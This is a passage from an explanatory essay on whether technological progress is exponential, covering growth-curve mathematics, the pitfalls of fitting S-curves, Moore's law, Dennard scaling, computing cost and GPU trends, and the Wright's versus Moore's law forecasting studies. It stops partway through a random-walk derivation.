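# Is technological progress exponential? Evidence from computing, and the case against extrapolating trends

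## What exponential, superexponential and S-shaped growth mean

Many measures of technology have grown exponentially for decades, meaning that they have risen by a roughly constant percentage each year. The best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which he later put at about two years. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, so a forecaster who extends the trend for a few more decades expects a very different future from one who thinks it will level off. Forecasters now disagree in this way about artificial intelligence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read its measurements as exponential growth since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the slowdown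 had already begun. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when AI will outperform the best programmers, Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on something faster and 10% on something slower.

### Exponential growth and the logarithmic axis

A quantity x grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every unit of time. Its rate of change is then proportional to its size, dx/dt = g·x, and the solution is

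x = x₀·e^(gt)

where x₀ is the starting value, t is time and g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.693/g. Since x does not appear in that expression, the step from 1 to 2 takes exactly as long as the step from one million to two million. A quantity that doubles every two years has a g of about 0.347 per year. Its gain over a full year is 41%, more than 34.7%, because the formula compounds continuously, and it gains a factor of ten roughly every 6.6 years.

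On an ordinary chart, a quantity that grows exponentially looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upward, and the apparent take-off moves to the right whenever someone adds newer data. A logarithmic axis removes this illusion by placing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 at equal distances, so that equal heights stand for equal ratios. Taking logarithms of x = x₀eᵍᵗ gives ln x = ln x₀ + gt, which is a straight line with slope g. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) used such an axis to show that a fixed doubling time describes the world economy since 10,000 BCE very badly, because output bends upward, away from the best straight line.

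On a logarithmic axis, an upward bend means that the percentage growth rate is rising, and a downward bend means that it is falling. A quantity that grows by the same absolute amount every year forever also bends downward, because that amount is a shrinking share of the total, so a downward bend need not mean that a ceiling is near. The axis can also make poor fits look good. If it spans ten powers of ten, a point that misses the line by a factor of two is only 3% of the chart's height away from it.

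### S-curves, and why early data hide the ceiling

Most technical capabilities do not grow exponentially for long. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* describes the usual course as slow growth, then a nearly exponential stretch, then a tapering towards some physical, economic or social limit, and treats Moore's law as an important exception. The standard formula for this course is the logistic curve, which adds one term to the exponential equation:

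dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/L)

Here L is the ceiling. While x is a tiny fraction of L, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x rises, the percentage growth rate falls steadily, and at L/2 it is half of what it was at the start. L/2 is also the inflection point, where the absolute gain per year peaks. Other S-shaped curves, such as the Gompertz curve, can have their inflection point at a different level. The Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point at about 37% of its ceiling.

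Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years. The table shows its value over 26 years with no ceiling, with a logistic ceiling of 10,000 and with a logistic ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 14 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 26 | 8,192 | 4,503 | 891 |

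After ten years and five doublings, the three curves are within about 3% of one another. At year 14, the curve with a ceiling of 10,000 is about 1% below the exponential and the lowest curve is 11% below it. An analyst with measurement errors of 10 or 15% could easily attribute even the larger gap to noise. The lowest curve reaches its inflection point just before year 20. By then it has gone through nine of the ten doublings its ceiling allows, and the exponential forecast is already twice the actual value.

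Early observations determine g well but reveal little about the ceiling L, because L enters the equation only through the fraction x/L, which is close to zero early on. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the true curve is exactly logistic, three error-free readings are enough to determine all its parameters, including the ceiling. But real readings contain errors, and real processes need not be logistic. Some S-curves follow a pure exponential up to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. For these curves, even infinitely many error-free observations from the lower half give no information about where the ceiling is.

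Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they sampled five noisy points before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. Both averages are close to the true ceiling, but their starting assumption spread the ceiling evenly between 0 and 2, so it was already centred on the right answer. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than in the average. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that a fit to points from the left side alone may fail outright or return very wide errors. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop in the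 middle of the curve.

The errors are also biased. According to Sandberg and colleagues, logistic fits to early data tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, regardless of their true values. An analyst who fits an S-curve to a steadily rising trend is therefore prone to conclude that growth is just starting to slow, and would have been prone to conclude the same five years earlier.

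A straight line on a logarithmic chart is no evidence against a ceiling. The technological forecasting entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, concludes that anyone who extrapolates an exponential has to consider every mechanism that might curtail it. But knowing that growth must end someday doesn't tell us when. That is the main complaint of Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about people who invoke S-curves to dismiss forecasts of AI progress. Estimating the date takes evidence from outside the curve, such as the physics of the device or the size of the market.

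### Growth that is faster than exponential

One equation covers exponential growth and its neighbours on either side:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+k)

Dividing by x shows what k does. The percentage growth rate is a·x^k, so k measures how that rate responds to the size already reached. At k = 0 it is constant and the growth is exponential. When k is negative the growth rate falls as x rises: k = −1/2 gives growth with the square of time, and k = −1 gives a straight line on an ordinary axis. When k is positive the growth rate climbs with x, and the curve is a hyperbola. For any k other than zero the solution is

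x = (x₀^(−k) − a·k·t)^(−1/k)

When k is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = x₀^(−k)/(a·k), and x goes to infinity at that time, whereas an exponential is finite at every date.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces the use of this equation for long-run human history to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted it to about two thousand years of population estimates. The fit was close, and it implied that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since slowed by half. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. A hyperbola that fits past growth must stop fitting before the date at which it reaches infinity, and anyone can calculate that date.

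If a quantity first doubles in 2 years and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings together take 20·(1 − 0.9^n) years. The quantity reaches 1,024 times its starting value after 13 years and passes a millionfold after 17.6, compared with 20 and 40 years at a fixed two-year doubling time. It completes its fiftieth doubling after 19.9 years. The total never reaches 20 years, however large n becomes, so infinitely many doublings fit into that span. This is the same hyperbolic growth as before, with k equal to about 0.15, because under the general law each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the last.

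Lifland and Jurkovic built this rule into the faster-than-exponential branch of their forecast. They applied it to the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal showed that the time horizon then becomes infinite in a time equal to the first doubling time divided by 0.1, regardless of its starting value. With their first doubling time of 4.5 months, that takes 45 months, whether the models start with a time horizon of fifteen minutes or a nanosecond. The forecast switched to another method once the models passed a threshold, so it never used the infinite part of the curve. The objection still has force, because the 10% reduction strongly affected the forecast date and the forecasters chose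 it largely by judgement.

titotal adds that "superexponential" is not the name of any single curve, and the members of the class differ in more than speed. Suppose the doublings take 2 years, then 1, then two thirds of a year, then half a year, with the nth lasting 2/n years. They shorten much more abruptly at first than in the 10% example. Yet the sum 2 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + … grows without limit, so the quantity never reaches infinity. After 20 years it has doubled about 12,000 times, which is an absurdly large number but a finite one.

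*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the general test for equations of the form dx/dt = f(x). Growth is superexponential if f(x)/x rises without limit, but x reaches infinity at a finite date only if the integral of 1/f(x), which adds up the time each small gain takes, has a finite total. Under dx/dt = x·ln x, growth is superexponential but x stays finite at every date. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential inside the exponent of another. Ord also gives the example of a measure x that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is superexponential, but if the pattern continues, x grows only as e^(0.05t²), which is also finite at every date. A few rising growth rates in a row therefore do not establish that a trend is hyperbolic.

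### How the choice of unit changes the shape

A curve's shape depends on the unit as well as on what is being measured. If x grows as e^(gt), its logarithm grows as gt, which is a straight line. One person can therefore call a history exponential and another call it linear without disagreeing about any fact.

Ord's example is computer chess, which has improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the rating system that players use. Some papers contrast this with exponential progress elsewhere, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds of one beating the other, and under the usual convention a gain of 120 Elo points about doubles those odds. A program that gains 120 points a year is therefore improving linearly in its rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

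Exponential growth remains exponential under some changes of measure. Counting in gigabytes instead of bytes leaves the doubling time unchanged, and squaring the quantity halves it. Dollars and operations per second also have a natural zero and ratios with a plain meaning, since a machine that performs twice as many operations per second does twice as much arithmetic in the same time. "Exponential" therefore has a definite meaning for the cost of a transistor or the speed of a processor.

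The shape of a trend in test scores depends partly on the scale. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so a long enough record of it has to flatten, even if the systems taking the test keep improving. Composite scales avoid that ceiling, but their designers choose how to space the points. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was launched, about five points on it corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so at that rate steady progress on the index means exponential growth in time horizon. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that treating time horizon as the true measure of capability has an odd result, because the step from Anthropic's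 Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would then exceed all previous progress in AI.

Whether a measure of progress becomes infinite can depend on the unit. If a quantity grows without bound by some date, so does its logarithm, but a measure with an upper limit cannot. Suppose a system fails once in 10 tasks, a year later once in 100, and a year after that once in 1,000. The number of tasks per failure grows tenfold a year, while the success rate rises only from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the system never failed, the first measure would be infinite and the second would be 100%. Ord points out that time horizons are somewhat like the first measure, so an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the system could still lack abilities that the test leaves out.

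## Computer hardware: which trends continued and which slowed

For about three decades, the number of components on a chip and the speed, cost and energy efficiency of computers improved together, and people came to call all of these trends "Moore's law". Since the mid-2000s, the trends have diverged.

### What Moore measured and what he predicted

Moore's original observation was about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, calculated how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so at first the cost per component falls almost in proportion. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some point the discarded chips cost more than the extra components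 save. Moore estimated that the cheapest number was 50 components per chip in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component.

The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling about every year. Moore saw no reason for this to stop for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's article on the origin of Moore's law, he drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

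Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, revisited the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Complexity had roughly doubled every year since 1959, a 65,000-fold increase over 16 years. He split the increase into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines and narrower spaces between them had allowed about 32 times as many components in a given area. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning layouts that used less of the surface for insulation and wiring.

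Moore saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines in the next several years, but he thought clever layouts could contribute another factor of four at most. Larger chips had supplied about 4.3 of the 16 doublings, finer lines 5 and clever layouts 6.7. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have produced a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that the rate would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s. The popular figure of 18 months does not appear in either paper.

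Moore made this forecast by asking what caused the growth and which of those causes was close to a limit. He did not fit a curve to the totals, which still looked like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

### Dennard scaling: why smaller once meant faster, cooler and cheaper

Moore's law covers only the number of components on a chip. Computers also became faster without overheating because of a set of design rules known as Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

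A transistor on a chip is a switch. Its gate is an electrode on a thin insulating layer above the silicon. When the gate voltage is above a threshold, current flows through the channel underneath, and when it is below the threshold, the current almost stops. If engineers shorten the channel and change nothing else, the voltage at its far end begins to interfere with the gate's control. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) avoided this by dividing the voltages and all dimensions, including the insulator's thickness, by the same factor κ. They also multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. Since voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the smaller switch behaves like the larger one.

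The benefits follow step by step:

- Each transistor covers 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit on the chip.
- The current through each transistor falls by κ. So does its capacitance, which determines how much charge the current must move to switch it. Switching time is proportional to voltage × capacitance / current, so it also falls by κ.
- The power of each transistor is voltage × current, which falls by κ². This exactly offsets the larger number of transistors, so the heat from each square millimetre does not change.
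- The energy per switching operation is power × time, which falls by κ³.

A typical new generation of chips had a κ of about 1.4, so it had twice as many transistors per unit area, each about 1.4 times as fast and using a little over a third as much energy per operation. The cost per transistor also fell, as long as the cost of processing the same area of silicon less than doubled. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with κ = 5, shrinking the channel from 5 micrometres to 1. After they scaled voltage and current by a factor of five, the measured curves for the two transistors were almost the same.

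*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a blog post, argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat of the added transistors would eventually have melted the chip. But transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling stopped working, because chip designers stopped raising clock speeds.

### Why Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s

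The 1974 paper already identified the weak point. A transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, and this leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. The thermal motion of electrons determines how steep the rise is, so the steepness depends on temperature and not on the size of the device. Figures in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) imply that lowering the threshold by about 80 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Dividing a threshold of 0.3 volts by 1.4, as in one generation of scaling, would therefore raise each transistor's leakage about twelvefold.

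While threshold voltages were high, engineers could lower them and ignore the leakage, but by the early 2000s the leakage was too large to ignore. Designers then chose the threshold by balancing leakage against speed, and the best balance put leakage power at about 30% of switching power. Because the threshold could no longer fall, lowering the supply voltage saved energy only by making circuits slower. Supply voltage had fallen in step with transistor size since the mid-1990s, but Horowitz and colleagues found that it fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation onward. The transistor's insulator also could not get much thinner. It had thinned by a factor of roughly a hundred since the early 1970s, to about a nanometre, and electrons were tunnelling through it. New insulating materials later reduced the tunnelling, but not the thermal leakage that kept the threshold from falling.

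The heat a chip produces per unit area is approximately

P = N·C·V²·f

where N is the number of transistors per unit area, C is the capacitance of each, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of steps the chip performs per second. Under Dennard's rules these change by κ², 1/κ, 1/κ² and κ, which multiply to 1. If V stays fixed, they multiply to κ², so the heat doubles with each generation. Even at a fixed clock frequency it rises by 40%.

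The industry had little room to absorb this because it had never followed the rules exactly. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through four generations. Designers also used techniques such as dividing the work into shorter steps to double the clock frequency with each generation, far more than faster transistors alone allowed. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the power per unit area of microprocessors rose about thirtyfold over the period. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004 and the stall in clock speeds to around 2006.

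### Parallel cores and specialised chips

Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and one approach was to use them to put several processors, called cores, on the same chip. Two cores at half speed can do the same work in the same time as one at full speed, and a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Since energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, cutting the voltage by 20% saves 36% of the energy. This works only if the software can split its work among the cores. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, adding cores can never make the program more than ten times faster.

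The effect shows in the standard SPEC tests of processor performance. Some of these measure how quickly a machine finishes one task, and others measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Coyle and Hampton found that progress on single tasks slowed around 2005. The number of tasks completed in a given time kept rising at about its old rate until around 2015.

The other approach was to build circuits for one kind of work. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy on overhead, such as working out which instruction comes next. Specialised hardware avoids much of this. Graphics processing units (GPUs) have many simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different data, which suits the matrix multiplications that modern AI relies on. In 2017 the chip maker NVIDIA added "tensor cores", units built only for such multiplications. The first version performed 64 multiply-and-add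 operations per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary GPU core.

Specialisation brings large gains, but each kind, such as adding tensor cores, gives its gain only once. Lowering numerical precision has a similar limit. Halving the number of bits per number usually doubles the speed, but AI chips have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4.

### Computing since manual calculation

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traced the cost of arithmetic back to before transistors, when clerks worked with pen and paper. He set the speed of manual calculation at 1, which is roughly adding two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplying them in 80. He rated 253 devices on that scale, up to the personal computers of 2006.

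Nordhaus linked several tests because no single one suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. For devices up to about 1944, he used the speed of addition. For early electronic computers, he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles, and for recent ones he used suites of test programs. He calculated the cost by spreading each machine's price over 2,000 hours of use a year, with 10% real interest and 10% depreciation, and adding its estimated running costs.

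He estimated that computing had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the measure. The low figure is for speed. The high figure is for the amount of computation that an hour's wages buy, which rose further because machines became cheaper while wages increased. Measured by price after inflation, the gain was about 7 trillion-fold.

Nordhaus's index links different tests across many orders of magnitude, so errors could accumulate. To check it, he had a 2000s Dell computer do nothing but multiply three-digit numbers and add five-digit ones. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a human with a pen, close to the index's figure of 410 billion. The data for machines built before 1945 are weaker, with estimates that differ by up to a factor of three. That difference hardly affects a total gain in the trillions, but it matters when measuring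 the slow growth before the war.

The gain came unevenly. Until the Second World War, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as manual calculation, and performance improved by around 3% a year, about as fast as productivity in the whole economy. In the statistical test for a break in the trend, 1944 fit best, although the years on either side fit almost as well. From then on the cost of computation fell very quickly. Nordhaus's figures imply that it halved every 1.5 years in the decade after 1945, every 1.9 years in 1965–1975, every 3.2 years in 1975–1985 and every 0.9 years in 1985–1995. He could not explain the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s.

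Over the whole period from 1850, growth was faster than exponential because its percentage rate rose sharply in the 1940s. The long-run average of about 20% a year fits neither the period before that rise nor the one after. The fast decline in cost began about twenty years before Moore's article, when electronics replaced mechanical parts and relays, and continued as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

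### The slowdown in cost after 2005

Coyle and Hampton extended this kind of series to 2022. They combined SPEC scores with release prices for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers, and used a separate dataset for GPUs. They report their rates as base-10 logarithms, so a rate of 19.5, which looks like a percentage, means that the cost falls by 36% a year. The table converts their rates into the years the cost of computation took to halve. The two mixed rows assume that GPUs grew from 1% of computing in 2006 to either 5% or about half by the end of the period.

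| Years for cost to halve | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 1.5 | 3.4 | 21 |
| GPUs | no data | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Mix ending at 5% GPUs | 1.5 | 3.3 | 16 |
| Mix ending at about half GPUs | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computation has continued to fall quickly and that the decline did not slow until the mid-2010s. In their own figures for CPUs, however, the rate of decline fell by more than half after 2005, when Dennard scaling ended.

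The 21-year figure overstates how much CPU progress slowed after 2015. It averages four tests, and the cost of computation rose in one of them, which times single tasks involving decimal arithmetic. The other three together give a halving time of nearly eight years, still much longer than the 1.5 years of the early 2000s. Some of the prices come from online retailers, and the later ones reflect the pandemic's chip shortages.

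The mixed rows show that the size of the slowdown depends on which computing we count. The old trend ended for software that runs on ordinary processors, but costs still halve every few years for work that suits a GPU. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much of the world's computing GPUs perform, so they had to assume a share.

Energy efficiency followed a similar course. In 2011 Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, and three colleagues reported that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the mid-1940s. Koomey and the chip engineer Samuel Naffziger later found that the doubling time at full load lengthened to about 2.7 years after 2000. Dennard's rules help explain the slowdown. A generation with κ = 1.4 cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 2.7 when the voltage falls along with the dimensions, but by a factor of only 1.4 when the voltage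 stays fixed.

### Chips in 2025 and 2026

The largest chips now have over 200 billion transistors, according to *Too cheap to matter* (2026), a paper on the abundance of microchips. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 in 1971, so the count has doubled about every two years for half a century, as Moore forecast in 1975.

Density has grown more slowly. NVIDIA's specifications list 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres for its P100 chip of 2016, and 80 billion on 814 square millimetres for the H100 of 2022, so density doubled about every three years. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, but it consists of two joined pieces of silicon, or dies, each with only 30% more transistors than the H100. NVIDIA switched to two dies because its chips were close to the largest area that the manufacturing equipment can print at once. The latest doubling in the number of transistors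 therefore came mostly from using more silicon, which does not make each transistor cheaper.

Chip manufacturers do not publish their prices for finished silicon wafers, so no reliable public series exists for the cost per transistor in the newest chips. The available evidence suggests that this cost is falling more slowly than before and, for some kinds of circuit, has stopped falling. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) puts the price of a leading-edge factory at $15–20 billion, and the industry has also needed more and more research to sustain the doublings. The clearest case is memory, where *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost per byte has stopped falling for both main types, SRAM (the fast memory on the processor) and DRAM (the main memory outside it). For DRAM it has been flat for over a decade. A standard SRAM cell consists of six transistors,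 so a flat cost per byte means a flat cost per transistor in that part of the chip. Transistors for logic are still shrinking, though more slowly than before.

AI chips have kept up the fast pace. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted exponential trends to 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic. Part of the 16-bit gain comes from the switch to lower precision, because the earliest chips had no 16-bit hardware and the series uses their 32-bit speeds instead. Peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, fell in NVIDIA's best chips after 2022, as the company used the chip space for AI instead.

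The most recent series on AI-chip price-performance comes from Epoch AI, which divided the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. It measures performance as operations multiplied by bits, so a move to lower precision does not count as a gain. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years.

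Three years is a short period for such a trend. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, which is only one and a third doublings, and nearly all of the increase came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison also supports a doubling every 1.7 years. The Blackwell GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as much computation, so it gives about 37 times as much per dollar.

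Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. The 16-bit performance per watt of each year's best NVIDIA GPU doubled every 1.57 years between 2007 and 2025, close to Koomey's figure for all computers before 2000. The comparison favors the newer chips because it covers only their peak speed on one kind of arithmetic. The rated power of NVIDIA's best GPU also rose, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, so efficiency accounts for most but not all of the gain in speed.

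Chips rarely reach these peak speeds, because they also have to fetch data. The speed at which NVIDIA's GPUs read their memory doubled only every 3.4 years, less than half as often as the speed of their 16-bit arithmetic. Dennard and colleagues predicted part of this problem in 1974, when they calculated that shrinking a wire does not make it faster. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, compares the energy used by two generations of chips. The energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, and the energy needed to read on-chip memory fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. The energy needed to read conventional external memory did not fall. A program that mostly moves data therefore gains much less from a new chip than the increase in peak speed implies.

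The table lists the main trends. For costs, the doubling time is the time the cost takes to halve.

| Measure | Doubling time | Period | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2 years | 1971–2024 | Near exponential, lately by joining dies |
| 16-bit speed of NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 1.4 years | 2007–2025 | Near exponential, with one-off gains |
| AI-chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 | Near exponential, in spurts |
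| 16-bit performance per watt, best NVIDIA GPUs | 1.6 years | 2007–2025 | Near exponential |
| Transistor density, NVIDIA's largest chips | 3 years | 2016–2022 | Slowed |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour, all computers | 1.6 years, then 2.7 | Before and after 2000 | Slowed |
| Cost of CPU computation | 1.5 years, then 3.4, then 8–21 | 2000–2005, 2005–2015, 2015–2022 | Slowed twice |
| Clock speed | None | Since about 2006 | Stopped |
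| DRAM cost per byte | None | Over a decade to 2025 | Stopped |

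## Cost trends across dozens of technologies and how far they predict

Researchers have also found steady cost trends outside computing, in airplanes, plastics, solar panels and beer. They describe these trends with two rival laws. The generalized Moore's law holds that a technology's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles. Economists call this second percentage the learning rate. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed Wright's law in 1936 after studying airplane costs, and *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives a learning rate of 20% for his airplanes.

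Under Moore's law, a technology gets cheaper over time, however much of it people make. Under Wright's law, it gets cheaper because people make more of it, so its cost falls more slowly when production stops growing.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

The first large statistical comparison came from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected yearly figures for the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They then compared six formulas for unit cost:

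- Moore's law, in which cost depends only on the date
- Wright's law, in which it depends on cumulative production
- Wright's law with a delay of one year
- Goddard's law, in which it depends on annual production, as it would if economies of scale were the only cause
- a formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen that combines cumulative and annual production
- a formula by Nordhaus that combines cumulative production and the date

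Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each past year, they fitted every formula to the data before that year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as much as one of half the true cost.

Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on later data, so it was dropped from the comparison. Of the other five formulas, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods. The Sinclair formula, and to a lesser extent Moore's law, did worse over long ones. These differences were small, and the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

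Forecasts based on cumulative production were more accurate than those based on annual production (Goddard's law), so makers probably learn from experience as well as gaining from scale. But the difference was small, which suggests that scale accounts for much of the fall in cost.

### Why time and production are hard to separate

Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Moore's and Wright's laws can fit the same data. Suppose that unit cost c falls exponentially at rate a, while cumulative production z grows exponentially at rate g:

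c = c₀·e^(−at) and z = z₀·e^(gt)

The second equation gives the time as t = ln(z/z₀)/g. Substituting this into the first gives

c = c₀·(z/z₀)^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law with an exponent of a/g. If a = 0.10 and g = 0.30, the exponent is 1/3, and each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79. The learning rate is therefore about 21%. The same figure follows from Moore's law alone, because production takes 2.3 years to double at this rate and the cost falls by 21% in that time.

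Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data. Their direct estimates of Wright's exponent nearly matched a/g across the 62 technologies.

We cannot tell from data of this kind which law is right, because their predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose a government subsidises a technology and doubles g from 0.30 to 0.60. Moore's law predicts that the cost will keep falling by about 10% a year, while Wright's law predicts that it will fall by 18%. Now suppose the market is saturated and annual production stays constant. After long growth at g = 0.30, cumulative production equals about 3.3 years of current output, so the next doubling takes 3.3 years, the one after it 6.7 and the third 13.3. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by 21% in each of these periods. If Wright's law describes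 the cause, exponential progress lasts only as long as production grows exponentially, and no market can grow that way forever.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) hindcast the costs of 51 technologies using Wright's law and Moore's law. The Wright's law forecasts, unlike the Moore's law ones, used the true later production figures, which no real forecaster has, but they were only slightly more accurate. When one law forecast too low a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

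They also explained why production gives so little extra information. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years. If annual production grows by about 10% a year and that growth rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of the total varies by only about 2 points. The total therefore grows almost steadily, and using it to predict prices is much like using time. For solar panels, Wright's law implied that the logarithm of the price would fall by 0.1209 a year, and Moore's law implied 0.1213.

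Causation may also run from cost to production. If something unrelated to production, such as research in another field, makes a product cheaper, people buy more of it. Suppose such research cuts the cost by about 10% a year (a = 0.10), each 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%, and demand grows by another 10% a year for other reasons. Production then grows at 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 a year. Fitting Wright's law to these figures gives a learning rate of 21%, even though production experience caused none of the fall in cost.

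According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), Nordhaus argued in 2014 that ignoring outside innovation in this way generally makes learning rates too high and can push the exponent above 1. An exponent above 1 means each doubling of production more than halves the cost. Seven of the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied have such exponents, including isopropyl alcohol, for which each doubling appears to cut the cost by 69%. Cumulative production of isopropyl alcohol grew by only about 2% a year, so a doubling takes 30 years, and many other things can make a chemical cheaper in that time.

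Wartime production offers a better test, because governments order weapons for military reasons, not because prices have fallen. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of the Second World War by Lafond and others, which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the falling cost of military products. That result gives some support to both laws. It also means that a subsidy for a new technology would lower its cost, but by less than a simple fit of Wright's law implies.

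### Moore's law as a random walk

A forecast is much more useful if we know how wrong it is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the expected error of forecasts based on Moore's law and tested it on 53 technologies.

Earlier studies usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated each year's deviation as separate from the others. Under that model, a shortage that raises the cost this year has no effect on the forecast for next year, which goes back to the line. Farmer and Lafond started instead from the latest cost:

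y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of unit cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The drift is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Applying the equation repeatedly from year 0 gives

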